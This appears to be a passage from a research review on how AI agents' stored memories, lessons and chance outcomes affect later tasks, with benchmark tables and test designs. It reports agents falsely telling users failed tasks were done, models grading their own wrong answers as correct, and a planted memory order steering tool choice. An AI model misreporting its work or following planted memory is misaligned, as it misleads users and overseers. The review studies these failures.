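| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

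Every agent started with 100 to 180 records, so the first row is not a fresh-context baseline. It does show that storing every run can be worse than adding no more records.

Xiong and colleagues also tested two rules for deleting records. One removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved of late. The other looks at how well tasks went when the agent used a record. It deletes the record once the agent has retrieved it more than n times and

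(1/m) × (sum of the scores on the m tasks that used it) ≤ β

where β is a threshold. With correct answers as the guide, this second rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Driving improved by less than a point. With a language model as the judge, the same rule reduced success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, because a poor judge can delete good records.

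Many of the deleted records had looked similar to the new task but had not led to a similar output. The rule is therefore a rough test of relevance that does not depend on how a task is worded. But it can delete a record only after the record has affected several decisions, and it may delete one just because the agent happened to retrieve it for hard tasks.

All three agents retrieved records of their own kind of task and copied the stored answers, rather than the fact that a run had failed. A rejected invoice contains no answer for the office agent to copy into a code review. Experience-following therefore explains how errors spread among similar tasks better than it explains contamination from unrelated ones.

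### Irrelevant facts about the user

The closest test of irrelevant memory comes from chat assistants. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models an average of ten remembered facts about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, some of the facts came from another area of the user's life and should not have affected the answer. A second model rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how much those facts distorted the answer, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered each case three times and failed the case if any answer failed.

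The median failure rate was 53%. The table shows ten of the models and how often each failed to make full use of a relevant fact in 100 other cases.

| Model | Let an irrelevant fact distort the answer | Failed to make full use of a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 11% |
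| Kimi K2 Thinking | 49.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91% | 12% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 seem to have avoided irrelevant facts partly by ignoring memory in general. Claude Opus 4.5 used relevant facts and still ignored most irrelevant ones. Thinking before answering had no consistent effect. Kimi K2 failed less often with it, and Qwen3 failed more often.

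These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. A model failed a case if any of its three attempts failed, so a rate of 53% means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed, depending on how evenly the failures were spread. Pulipaka and colleagues also used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. When they shuffled the memories among the cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Evidently, most irrelevant facts have little effect, and the ones that cause failures have some apparent connection to the question, such as a shared phrase or broad theme.

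The layout of the memories makes a modest difference. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, including the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same cases. They grouped the facts under headings such as "Health" and "Finance" without changing or removing any. The best version, which let a model add its own headings, reduced failures by an average of 8.8 percentage points from a baseline of 56.2%. Every model improved, and failures to use relevant facts also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A fixed set of headings reduced distortion by 5.7 points.

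Scores are safe to compare only within one paper, because the same model's failure rate differs between the two papers by as much as the average benefit of the headings. With an ordinary list of memories, GLM-4.7 failed 47% of the cases in the first paper and 58.5% in the second, while GPT-OSS-120B failed 59.5% in the first and 51% in the second.

PersistBench shows that irrelevant memories can affect a model, but its memories are facts about a person rather than outcomes of tasks, and none of its tests involved an agent carrying out a task. The rating also depends on what a reader can see in the answer. If a remembered failure made the office agent slightly stricter, its review might still look normal. A low failure rate on PersistBench therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

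### Lessons from other kinds of programming

Memories of quite different tasks can also help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on six benchmarks, from short puzzles to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could retrieve three memories, all from the other five. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5 mini solved in at least one of three attempts, with four ways of storing the same runs.

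| What the agent retrieved | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Commands and their results | 53.4% |
| Reusable sequences of steps | 53.8% |
| Summaries of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

Judging by the benchmark scores, the insights helped the agent solve about 18 more tasks out of 491. This gain is small, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder also improved, by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from general working habits, such as inspecting the code first and testing a change before submitting it. Borrowed algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit.

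Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of harm. A memory that seemed relevant to the new task could introduce false assumptions, as when an agent applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ task. Memories about testing could lead the agent to trust its own superficial checks instead of the task's formal requirements. The agent could also apply an otherwise good practice that broke the new task's rules.

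The average gain hides such losses. With raw commands in memory, for instance, success on Terminal-Bench fell from 31.5% to 27.0%, even though the overall average rose. A designer who looked only at the average could therefore miss new errors introduced by shared memory.

The experiment shows that carryover between different kinds of programming is useful on balance. It used memories from both successful and failed runs but didn't compare the two, so it doesn't show whether a failure in one kind of programming makes the agent more cautious in another.

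### Raw records or rules

Wang and colleagues found in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that stored rules often did harm, which seems to conflict with the advantage of general insights. They tested three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments) and a simulated web shop. Each agent practiced for ten rounds, updating its memory from its own runs, and then attempted new tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

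| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, agents did better with every kind of memory than with none, despite the paper's title. But adding rules to the records made agents perform worse in seven of the nine combinations. On ScienceWorld, Llama 4 Scout solved 7.2% of the tasks with both records and rules, compared with 9.4% with no memory.

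Wang and colleagues suggest a cause they call *error reproduction*. A wrong rule influences a run, the run goes into memory, and a model later draws the same wrong rule from it. Deleting the original rule doesn't stop this, because the runs it influenced are still in memory. So far the evidence is only an association between earlier and later rules, which might also arise because a model reasons the same way each time and so repeats its mistakes.

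Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but writes new guidance for every task and discards it afterward. For each task, the agent has four options. It can read past records as they are, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a broader plan from successes, or derive warnings from failures. It normally picks the option with the highest value of

r + c √(ln N / n)

where r is the option's average reward on similar past tasks, with recent ones counting slightly more. N is the number of past tasks it consults (up to ten), n is how many of them used this option, and c controls how willing the agent is to try options it has seldom used. Each extra model call for writing guidance costs 0.05, so a success that needed one such call earns 0.95.

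A direct comparison supports discarding the guidance. Storing it for later tasks instead lowered Llama 4 Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 96.0% to 92.7%. On the web shop, Llama 4 Scout dropped 12.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-Next dropped 6.7.

The office agent could benefit in the same way, since a rule such as "Verify every detail before approving anything" would last only for the task for which the agent wrote it. But the rejected invoice would stay in the records. If the agent retrieved it for the code review and chose to derive warnings from failures, it could write the same rule again. The choice among the four options also depends on earlier outcomes, so a chance failure could influence that choice too.

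The two sets of results may differ because the memories came from different sources. Wang and colleagues' agents reused experience from the same benchmark, where detailed steps often still applied, and their mistakes could accumulate over ten rounds. Kim and colleagues built their memories once, from runs without memory, and used them on other benchmarks, where detailed steps were less likely to fit. Anti-Persistence also uses abstract advice, but generates it after the new task is known. No experiment has varied both how different the tasks are and the number of rounds, so this explanation remains a guess.

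Raw records can also fail because their commands are out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents relevant records of successful ALFWorld runs. The success rate of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 72.4% to 20.1%. Shortening the records barely helped. The records used an older wording for some commands, and correcting 19 of 877 lines raised success to 82.1%. A researcher who saw only the drop might have wrongly blamed irrelevant memories.

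### Experience that is out of date

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure directly. Six models learned to use a calendar, task list or mail service and then received a similar task. In some cases the service had changed without notice. For example, the "attendees" field for an event had been renamed "guests". The service accepted the old name but ignored it, so it stored the event without participants.

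In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a setting but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for those with valid experience and 23% for those with out-of-date experience.

This is harm from stale knowledge, not contamination. The numbers even show when relying on experience makes sense. If the experience is still valid with probability v, using it succeeds at a rate of

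1.00v + 0.23(1 − v)

which exceeds 0.63 when v is above about 0.52. An agent that can't check is therefore better off trusting its experience unless the service has changed in nearly half of all cases.

But the agents could usually check the documentation, and experience made them stop doing so. When a single search could find complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded at least 88% of the time, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded between 26% and 49% of the time. At most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting. In 347 of the 348 failed runs where complete documentation was available, they told the user that the task was done.

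A notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation worked nearly every time when it appeared next to the request, but lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt. Telling agents to inspect the stored result raised success to 91%, and when the documentation was incomplete, it raised success from 23% to 69%. This instruction also more than doubled the number of model calls.

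Such a check works because the agent can see in the calendar whether the event is right. It would help less with contamination, because a code review ends in a judgment, and rereading that judgment wouldn't show the agent that an old invoice had influenced it.

### Checking whether a memory applies

Keeping the evidence for each lesson is one way to catch bad ones. Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to an account of why the run succeeded or failed, and both to the full run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to look at the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. If the office agent checked the source of its rule about verifying every detail, it would find that the rule came from one mistake about a currency.

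Across eight test sets, agents averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. On tasks that the agent had mostly solved without memory, the failure rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. The links also halved the failures that the judge attributed to wrong or misplaced lessons, from 26 to 13. The extra reading increased the cost per task by 17%.

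The evidence may not account for all of this improvement. Agents with links did better than agents with only the lessons, even in runs where they never opened a source, and they reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to question lessons may have made them more selective.

The links also helped with lessons from failures. On a crafting game and ScienceWorld, failed runs alone provided more useful lessons than successful runs alone, but they also caused more failures on tasks the agent could already solve. Adding links reduced the rate of these failures from 9.3% to 7.1% on the game and from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. This is a reason to keep failures with their circumstances rather than delete them.

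A warning can help when a likely confusion is known in advance. When Zhu and colleagues' system retrieves a memory about heating, it also retrieves related memories about cooling and adds a warning not to confuse them. Removing these warnings lowered the score on ScienceWorld from 96.7 to 78.7 and on ALFWorld from 98.6 to 89.5, but on realistic websites only from 45.6 to 43.8. The ScienceWorld test had just 23 tasks, so its figure is uncertain. The system recognizes only two pairs of opposites (heating/cooling and creating/deleting), so it would not warn an agent against confusing the approval of an invoice with the approval of code.

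An agent can also ignore its memories when none fits the task well, but similarity is a crude way to judge fit. Pulipaka and colleagues tried admitting only facts whose cosine similarity to the question was at least 0.6. Distorted answers fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use relevant facts rose from 20% to 97%. When a model chose the facts instead, distorted answers fell only to 31%, but failures to use relevant facts rose only from 19% to 27%. Kim and colleagues found that letting a model choose can also work less well than using similarity alone. On three coding benchmarks, agents averaged 63.0% with the three most similar memories, 59.8% when a model picked three from the 20 most similar, and 58.4% with no memories. It may be hard to tell before a task starts which memories will be useful.

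Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, moves the decision to a later point. The system first answers a question without using any lessons from past searches. A lesson can then change the answer only if it passes four checks:

1. It suits the kind of text that the agent is searching, such as a conversation or a novel.
2. It preserves the form of answer that the question asks for.
3. The change stays within what the retrieved evidence supports.
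4. Lessons of this type have improved answers in other conversations.

If any check fails, the system keeps its first answer. On questions about long conversations, the method raised GPT-4o mini's score to 60.4 out of 100, compared with 54.5 for the best competing system. On questions about long stories, it changed only 16 of 300 answers and raised the score from 38.7 to 39.4. Li tested small, older models on question answering and did not test agents that take actions.

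This order would suit the code review, because the first answer shows what the office agent would decide without its memory. The agent could review the code, then open the memory and change its verdict only for a reason that concerns the code. A limit on file size could be such a reason, unlike a wrong currency. The first review would need a separate context, because a model that has already read about the failed invoice can't reliably ignore it.

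## Lessons written from chance outcomes

The wrong currency was the agent's own mistake, but even if it had entered everything correctly, the payment could have failed because a server was down for a minute. A lesson from that failure would be based only on bad luck, yet the agent might follow it for months.

People also show *outcome bias*, which means they let a lucky or unlucky outcome affect how they judge a decision when it has no bearing on the decision's quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but otherwise relieves pain and adds five years of life. The students' average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died, although the physician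 had known the same facts in both versions.

An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If nobody else knows what the physician knew, a death is some reason to suspect that the physician overlooked a warning sign. Baron and Hershey therefore told the students everything relevant that the physician had known. Outcomes can also inform later choices. A red card from a deck of unknown composition suggests that the deck has many red cards, but a red card from an ordinary full deck adds no information because the deck's composition is already known.

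Most people accept that outcomes should not count in such a case, but still let outcomes affect their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and the seven who said outcomes should not count still rated successes higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and by 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The stated risk was 8% in the version that ended in success and 2% in the version that ended in death, so people gave the better decision the lower rating.

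### From one accident to a lasting rule

An agent that writes lessons can turn this kind of misjudgment into a standing instruction. ReasoningBank, for example, uses one prompt after a success and another after a failure. After a failure, the model is told to "first reflect and think why the trajectory failed" and then to suggest how to prevent it. The prompt doesn't mention the possibility that the decision was sound and the agent was unlucky.

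An agent can easily record a failure lesson about a good tool by chance. If a tool works 87% of the time and the agent writes a lesson after every run, the chance of at least one failure lesson is about 50% after five runs (1 − 0.87⁵) and 75% after ten. ReasoningBank never prunes its memory, so these lessons stay there.

### An experiment with two tools

Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson from a chance outcome changes an agent's next decision. The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that cost the same. A log recorded the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. If runs were independent, one more result could not make the worse tool the better choice, as in the earlier calculation with tools A and B.

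Each trial had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a failure. Every failure was a passing error, such as an unavailable server.
2. A language model read the run and wrote a lesson from it, using ReasoningBank's prompts with small changes.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then named the tool it would use first in the next run.

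No tool actually ran. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting them.

The memory item was one of eight kinds. The models wrote six of these as lessons, one from a success and one from a failure under each of three instructions. The first instruction was ReasoningBank's own. The second added a note to judge the decision only by what the agent had known beforehand. The third used the same wording after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The other two kinds were a true but irrelevant fact about the work and a planted order to use the worse tool.

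The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a run with the better one, averaged over the eleven models.

| Memory item | After a reported failure | After a reported success |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank lesson from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| ReasoningBank lesson from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Lesson from the failure, with the added note | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Lesson from the success, with the added note | 0.6% | 0.0% |
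| Lesson from the failure, same wording for both outcomes | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Lesson from the success, same wording for both outcomes | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Planted order | 17.6% | 15.0% |

The main result is how much more the previous outcome mattered when memory held the lesson from that outcome than when it held an irrelevant fact:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

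The 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 to 12.6. With an irrelevant fact in memory, the reported failure changed the models' choices by only 0.3 points, so the models handled a single failure correctly when they had the log. The lesson added no observations to those in the log and the report of the previous run, but with it the models chose the worse tool about one time in nine.

The lesson added nothing to the log, but the prompt did not indicate this. It described the memory items only as coming from earlier runs of the task, so the models could have treated a lesson as reflecting experience beyond the log. That would justify giving it some weight, but hardly enough to outweigh hundreds of recorded runs.

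If one tool works 87% of the time and the other 65%, an agent that chooses the worse one 11.2 percentage points more often would lower the success rate of its next run by about 2.5 points. For the most affected model, the drop would be nearly 8 points.

### Bad luck, good luck and the choice of model

Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again 0.4% of the time when they had the lesson from that success and 0.3% when they had an irrelevant fact instead. The corresponding contrast was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.5. People show outcome bias after good luck as well as bad.

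ReasoningBank's prompts may explain the difference, because the failure prompt is worded as if something went wrong and includes an instruction to suggest a remedy. The scripts may also have contributed, because they differed in more than the quality of the choice. The agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool, citing that tool's reliability.

The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half without it. Switching tools in the worlds without the statement is not clearly an error, since the failure could signal a lasting fault, but the models seldom switched without the lesson in memory. With an irrelevant fact there instead, they chose the worse tool after a failure in 0.4% of all cases, which means at most about 0.8% in the worlds without the statement. The two halves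 used different worlds, so the comparison doesn't prove that the statement itself reduced the effect.

The effect also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions that make up the main contrast. The effect was 3.1 points for GPT-6 Luna and 4.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For the other models, it ranged from 10.5 for Grok 4.7 to 35.2 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only its own lessons, so the unaffected models may write better lessons, read them more critically, or both. Giving Qwen's lessons to Opus and Opus's lessons to Qwen would help separate these explanations.

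### Why the lesson needed a reported failure

A lesson from a failure had almost no effect when the models were told that the previous run had succeeded. They then chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% when they were told it had failed.

The wording of some lessons suggests a reason. In one, Qwen advised trying the other backup tool immediately, in the same run, if the first one failed. This is sensible for recovering from an error, but the next session started a new run, and Qwen applied the advice to its first choice there because the tool had failed the time before. If the tool had been reported to succeed, the advice would not have applied.

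Grok made a similar mistake with a lesson that never named the worse tool. It had called a tool's historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check" and recommended switching after the first infrastructure error. Searching for the names of bad tools would be a poor way to find harmful lessons. Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from these failures and was unaffected, while Grok named it in none.

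In one lesson, Opus 5.5 accounted well for chance. It described the event as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool with the better record. The agent did so in the next session, but it also chose that tool when its memory held only an irrelevant fact, so the lesson may have made no difference.

Nakayashiki's experiment can't show whether models usually go wrong when writing the lesson, by turning an accident into advice against a good tool, or when reading it, by misapplying sound recovery advice. The lesson might also matter partly because it mentions the failure a second time. Testing that would require a memory item that records the failure as a plain fact, with no advice. The experiment had no such item, and no session in which the model saw the lesson without the result of the previous run.

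### Changing how the model writes lessons

Both changes to the writing instruction reduced the average effect, but neither worked for every model. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

| Model | ReasoningBank lesson | Same wording for both outcomes | With the added note | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
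| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The added note clearly helped DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, but not Qwen, Mistral or Kimi. It resembles Baron and Hershey's advice to review a decision from the position of the person who made it. They also warn that understanding the bias is not enough to remove it. Mistral, for instance, was given the note and still recommended switching tools after an error "even if the first tool has higher historical reliability".

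Using the same instruction after both outcomes helped every model in the table except Mistral. That instruction also invited the model to recommend no change, so it isn't clear which of the two differences mattered.

Nakayashiki tested both changes only with failures that were due to chance. An instruction that makes a model more likely to write "no change needed" could also make it slower to detect a broken tool. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a lasting fault, a single failure was enough to justify switching.

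### Chance over a long series of tasks

Nakayashiki's models read one lesson once, but an agent in use keeps adding lessons, and each lesson can affect the runs that produce the next one. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents with two memory systems, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, three times on the same web tasks in the same order. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

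Ye and colleagues gave the model the true result of every task when it wrote its lessons, so mistaken grades can't explain the variation. They attribute it to small, random early differences that grow as the agent reuses its lessons. The evidence is only suggestive, because three runs give a rough estimate of variation and both memory methods share a baseline.

The order of the tasks also mattered. WebArena's default order starts with mostly easy tasks. In that order, ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the success rate was 4.5 points lower than without memory. They suspect that vague instructions contributed. For example, the model had written lessons that recommended programming interfaces, although the agent could use only a browser. Clearer instructions, feedback and grading criteria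 recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Many agents grade their own work, as ReasoningBank does, so some of the outcomes they store are wrong. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and mark their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

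The researchers then studied an agent that turned 1,534 questions into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier attempts and the grades it had given them. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four attempts was a wrong query that it had graded as correct, and 61% when all four were.

A simple model shows how such errors can build up. Let p be the share of wrong queries among the memories that the agent trusts. Asadolahi and colleagues estimate the agent's error rate as

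e = 0.32 + 0.38p

The agent marked 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones as correct. The share of wrong queries among new trusted memories is therefore

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e))

If memory had no effect on errors, e would stay at 0.32 and this share would be 28%. With the feedback, p settles at about 45%, close to the observed 42%. Part of the link between bad memories and errors may arise because a question that resembles earlier failures is hard for the same reason. The link held among simple, moderate and challenging questions, but these categories are broad, so difficulty may still vary within each.

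Changing the grades gives better evidence that they matter. The researchers' method, LUCID, lowers the grade of a stored query if it crashes, returns nothing, or searches for a name that was not in the question. Averaged over two task orders, the agent was right 52.4% of the time without memory, 54.0% with memory it had graded itself, and 56.9% with the corrected grades.

Asking a stronger model to check the grades helped much less than looking up evidence. When GPT-5.4 reviewed Haiku's factual answers, it tended to err on the same questions as Haiku, and its grades correlated with the truth at only 0.29. Checking the answers against retrieved information raised the correlation to 0.76.

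An evaluator's preferences can also enter memory, as in the earlier example of long answers, which comes from *Memory Contagion*. In that study, an agent wrote four answers to each question, and the one the evaluator scored highest went into memory. The study then measured how much another agent's behavior changed when it used this memory instead of an unbiased one. The distance was 13.2 for DeepSeek V4-Chat, but zero for the newer V4-Pro and for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Summarizing the memories reduced the 13.2 to 2.0. The abstract also reports a large effect for a preference for authoritative sources, but that figure came from one run, and there was no effect in 15 controlled runs. The result for length is fragile too, because the biased answers were barely longer than the unbiased ones, averaging 298 words compared with 290.

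Better grading would help with false or biased outcomes, but not with bad luck. A perfect grader would still record a chance failure as a failure, and the model could still draw the wrong lesson from it.

### Lessons that reach other tasks

In Nakayashiki's experiment, each run repeated the same task with the same two tools. The results therefore show that a chance outcome can affect an agent's later decisions within one kind of task, but not whether it affects decisions in a different kind. A payment that fails by accident might lead the office agent to abandon a good payment tool the next day. Whether the failure would also make the agent stricter about picture code remains untested.

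A lesson's effect on later tasks may depend on its wording. In a preliminary study for *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a lesson after each episode, and the researchers tested the lesson on other tasks. Many lessons helped with tasks like the original but did harm on tasks that only looked similar. Broad, vague lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on these tasks and on tasks the agent could already solve. The study did not compare lessons from successes with lessons from failures, so it does not show whether the outcome behind a lesson affects how much harm it does.

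Tang and colleagues propose testing every lesson before storing it. Their system tries the lesson temporarily and keeps it only if it meets three conditions:

- The average gain on tasks where it should help is at least η.
- The share of failures on tasks chosen to expose overly broad advice is at most δ.
- The average loss on tasks the agent already solves is at most β.

If a lesson is useful in a limited range of cases but fails outside it, the system narrows the lesson's scope once and tests it again. In the researchers' benchmarks, this reduced harmful stored lessons to 3.6%.

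Such a test could catch a rule that came from bad luck if the system repeats each trial often enough. In a single pair of trials, there is about an 8.5% chance (0.65 × 0.13) that a tool that works 65% of the time will succeed while one that works 87% of the time fails, which would make the lesson to switch appear to have helped. The test also needs results that a program can check, which is easier for a payment than for a judgment about whether code is good enough to approve.

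## How to test for contamination

To find out whether a failed payment makes the office agent stricter about code, a researcher has to change the result of the payment and nothing else. Suppose an invoice doesn't show its currency, so the agent has to guess between euros and dollars and enters euros. The researcher saves the session at that point and makes two copies, so everything the agent wrote before the result is identical. One copy receives the message "Payment rejected" and the other "Payment accepted". The researcher then gives both copies the same code to review. Because the agent had to guess the currency, a rejection isn't evidence that it read the invoice carelessly.

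Let Y be 1 if the agent sends the code back and 0 if it approves. For code change i, the effect of the earlier outcome is

Δᵢ = P(Yᵢ = 1 | rejected) − P(Yᵢ = 1 | accepted)

The researcher wants to estimate the average of Δᵢ over all the code changes, which is called the *estimand*. It is zero if the agent ignores the payment and positive if a failure makes it stricter. A researcher who can't copy sessions can assign the result at random, which makes the two groups alike on average.

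The success and rejection messages should have the same length and layout. The agent's reply is harder to control, because an agent usually apologizes or tries again after a rejection and so writes more than it does after a success. If the code review immediately follows the message, Δ measures the effect of the message alone. Letting the agent reply first is closer to ordinary use, but Δ then includes the effect of the reply, and the two conditions no longer have the same length. It makes sense to run both versions.

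The agent's earlier action also has to be the same in both copies. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models after a tool call had failed. On one benchmark, the models wrote exactly the same call again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so it came from having the call in the transcript. Comparing a session with a failed call to one with no call would therefore mostly measure copying.

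### Separating the outcome from the history around it

A fresh-context baseline shows what the agent would decide with no history. If the agent decides differently with a history, the cause could be the earlier outcome, the length of the history or its format. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, for example, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 89.6% of 48 tasks without its earlier replies in the input and on 68.8% with them. The history lowered the success rate, but this comparison can't show which part of it was responsible.

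A neutral-history control separates these effects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents look for answers in small collections of invented documents. Some agents started with a record of ten searches along a dead end. Others started with ten searches that found only neutral documents, with the same number of results and nearly the same total length. The researchers measured how often each agent switched to a productive line of search:

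p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Here p₀ is the switching rate with no history, p_N the rate with the neutral history and p_D the rate with the dead end. For Qwen3-Next, the rates were 100%, 87% and 23.5%. Having a history therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead end accounts for the other 63.5. The neutral history had no effect on the other eight models.

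Wang, An and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cost of Failure* that failed actions lowered an agent's success rate mostly because they added text. They interrupted Qwen3-8B partway through household tasks in ALFWorld and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns with the same number of tokens. Neither insertion changed the state of the household or the number of remaining actions. Three failures lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points, and three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. Without the neutral turns, the researchers would have overestimated the effect of the failures themselves about threefold.

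The length of a model's earlier replies doesn't always affect its scores. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replacing each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069 on a subset of conversations, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised them by 0.068. For one model, the researchers also reran conversations without editing them, because they had selected conversations that went badly and some of those would go better on a second try by chance.

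The neutral history also needs care, because an even mix of successes and failures may not be neutral. Sid-Ali's balanced verdicts moved later judgments much more than factual questions did. For the office agent, a good control would be a third copy of the session with the message "Payment pending", which has the same invoice and almost the same length but no outcome. Comparing the other two copies with this one would also show whether the failure made the agent stricter or the success made it more lenient.

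### Crossing the outcome with relatedness

An effect of the failed payment is easier to interpret next to the effects of failures that should matter. The code review can stay the same while the earlier task varies:

- **Same task:** the agent reviewed another change to the picture code.
- **Same skill:** it checked a database script for errors.
- **Different domain:** it paid the invoice.

Each earlier task ends in success or failure, and the instructions either state that its result is irrelevant to later work or don't say whether it is. With three levels, this makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, plus the controls. Since the earlier tasks differ in content, the researcher should compare the effects of success and failure across the levels, not the raw rejection rates.

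Unrelated tasks can also look related. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tested a memory system on look-alike requests for which an old correction was wrong. For example, a database query for people aged "at least 18" needs the operator >=, but one for people "strictly above" 18 needs >. A test for contamination could also reword the invoice task to see whether the verb "approve", which both requests use, affects the agent's decision.

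Using every code change both with and without the statement of independence would isolate the statement's effect. Nakayashiki could not isolate that effect by comparing two different sets of worlds.

The test should include clearly good and clearly bad code changes as well as borderline ones. A stricter agent sends back more of both good and bad code. An agent that has become worse at reviewing sends back more good code but less bad code, so its overall rejection rate may not change. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

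| Explanation | Code review after a failure, compared with a success | Earlier task from a different domain | Independence stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | More caution if the tasks share a cause | Little or no effect | No effect |
| Hot-hand fallacy or assimilation | More code sent back, good and bad | Effect remains, perhaps weaker | Effect remains |
| Gambler's fallacy or contrast | Less code sent back, good and bad | Effect remains, perhaps weaker | Effect remains |
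| General degradation from a long history | No difference, but more mistakes than in a fresh context | Same | Same |
| Self-conditioning | More mistakes of both kinds | Effect remains if the agent is continuing a failing role | Effect remains |

Asking the agent for a prediction before it sees the code would help distinguish the fallacies from assimilation and contrast. The question should be asked in a separate copy of the session, because answering it could influence the agent's verdict.

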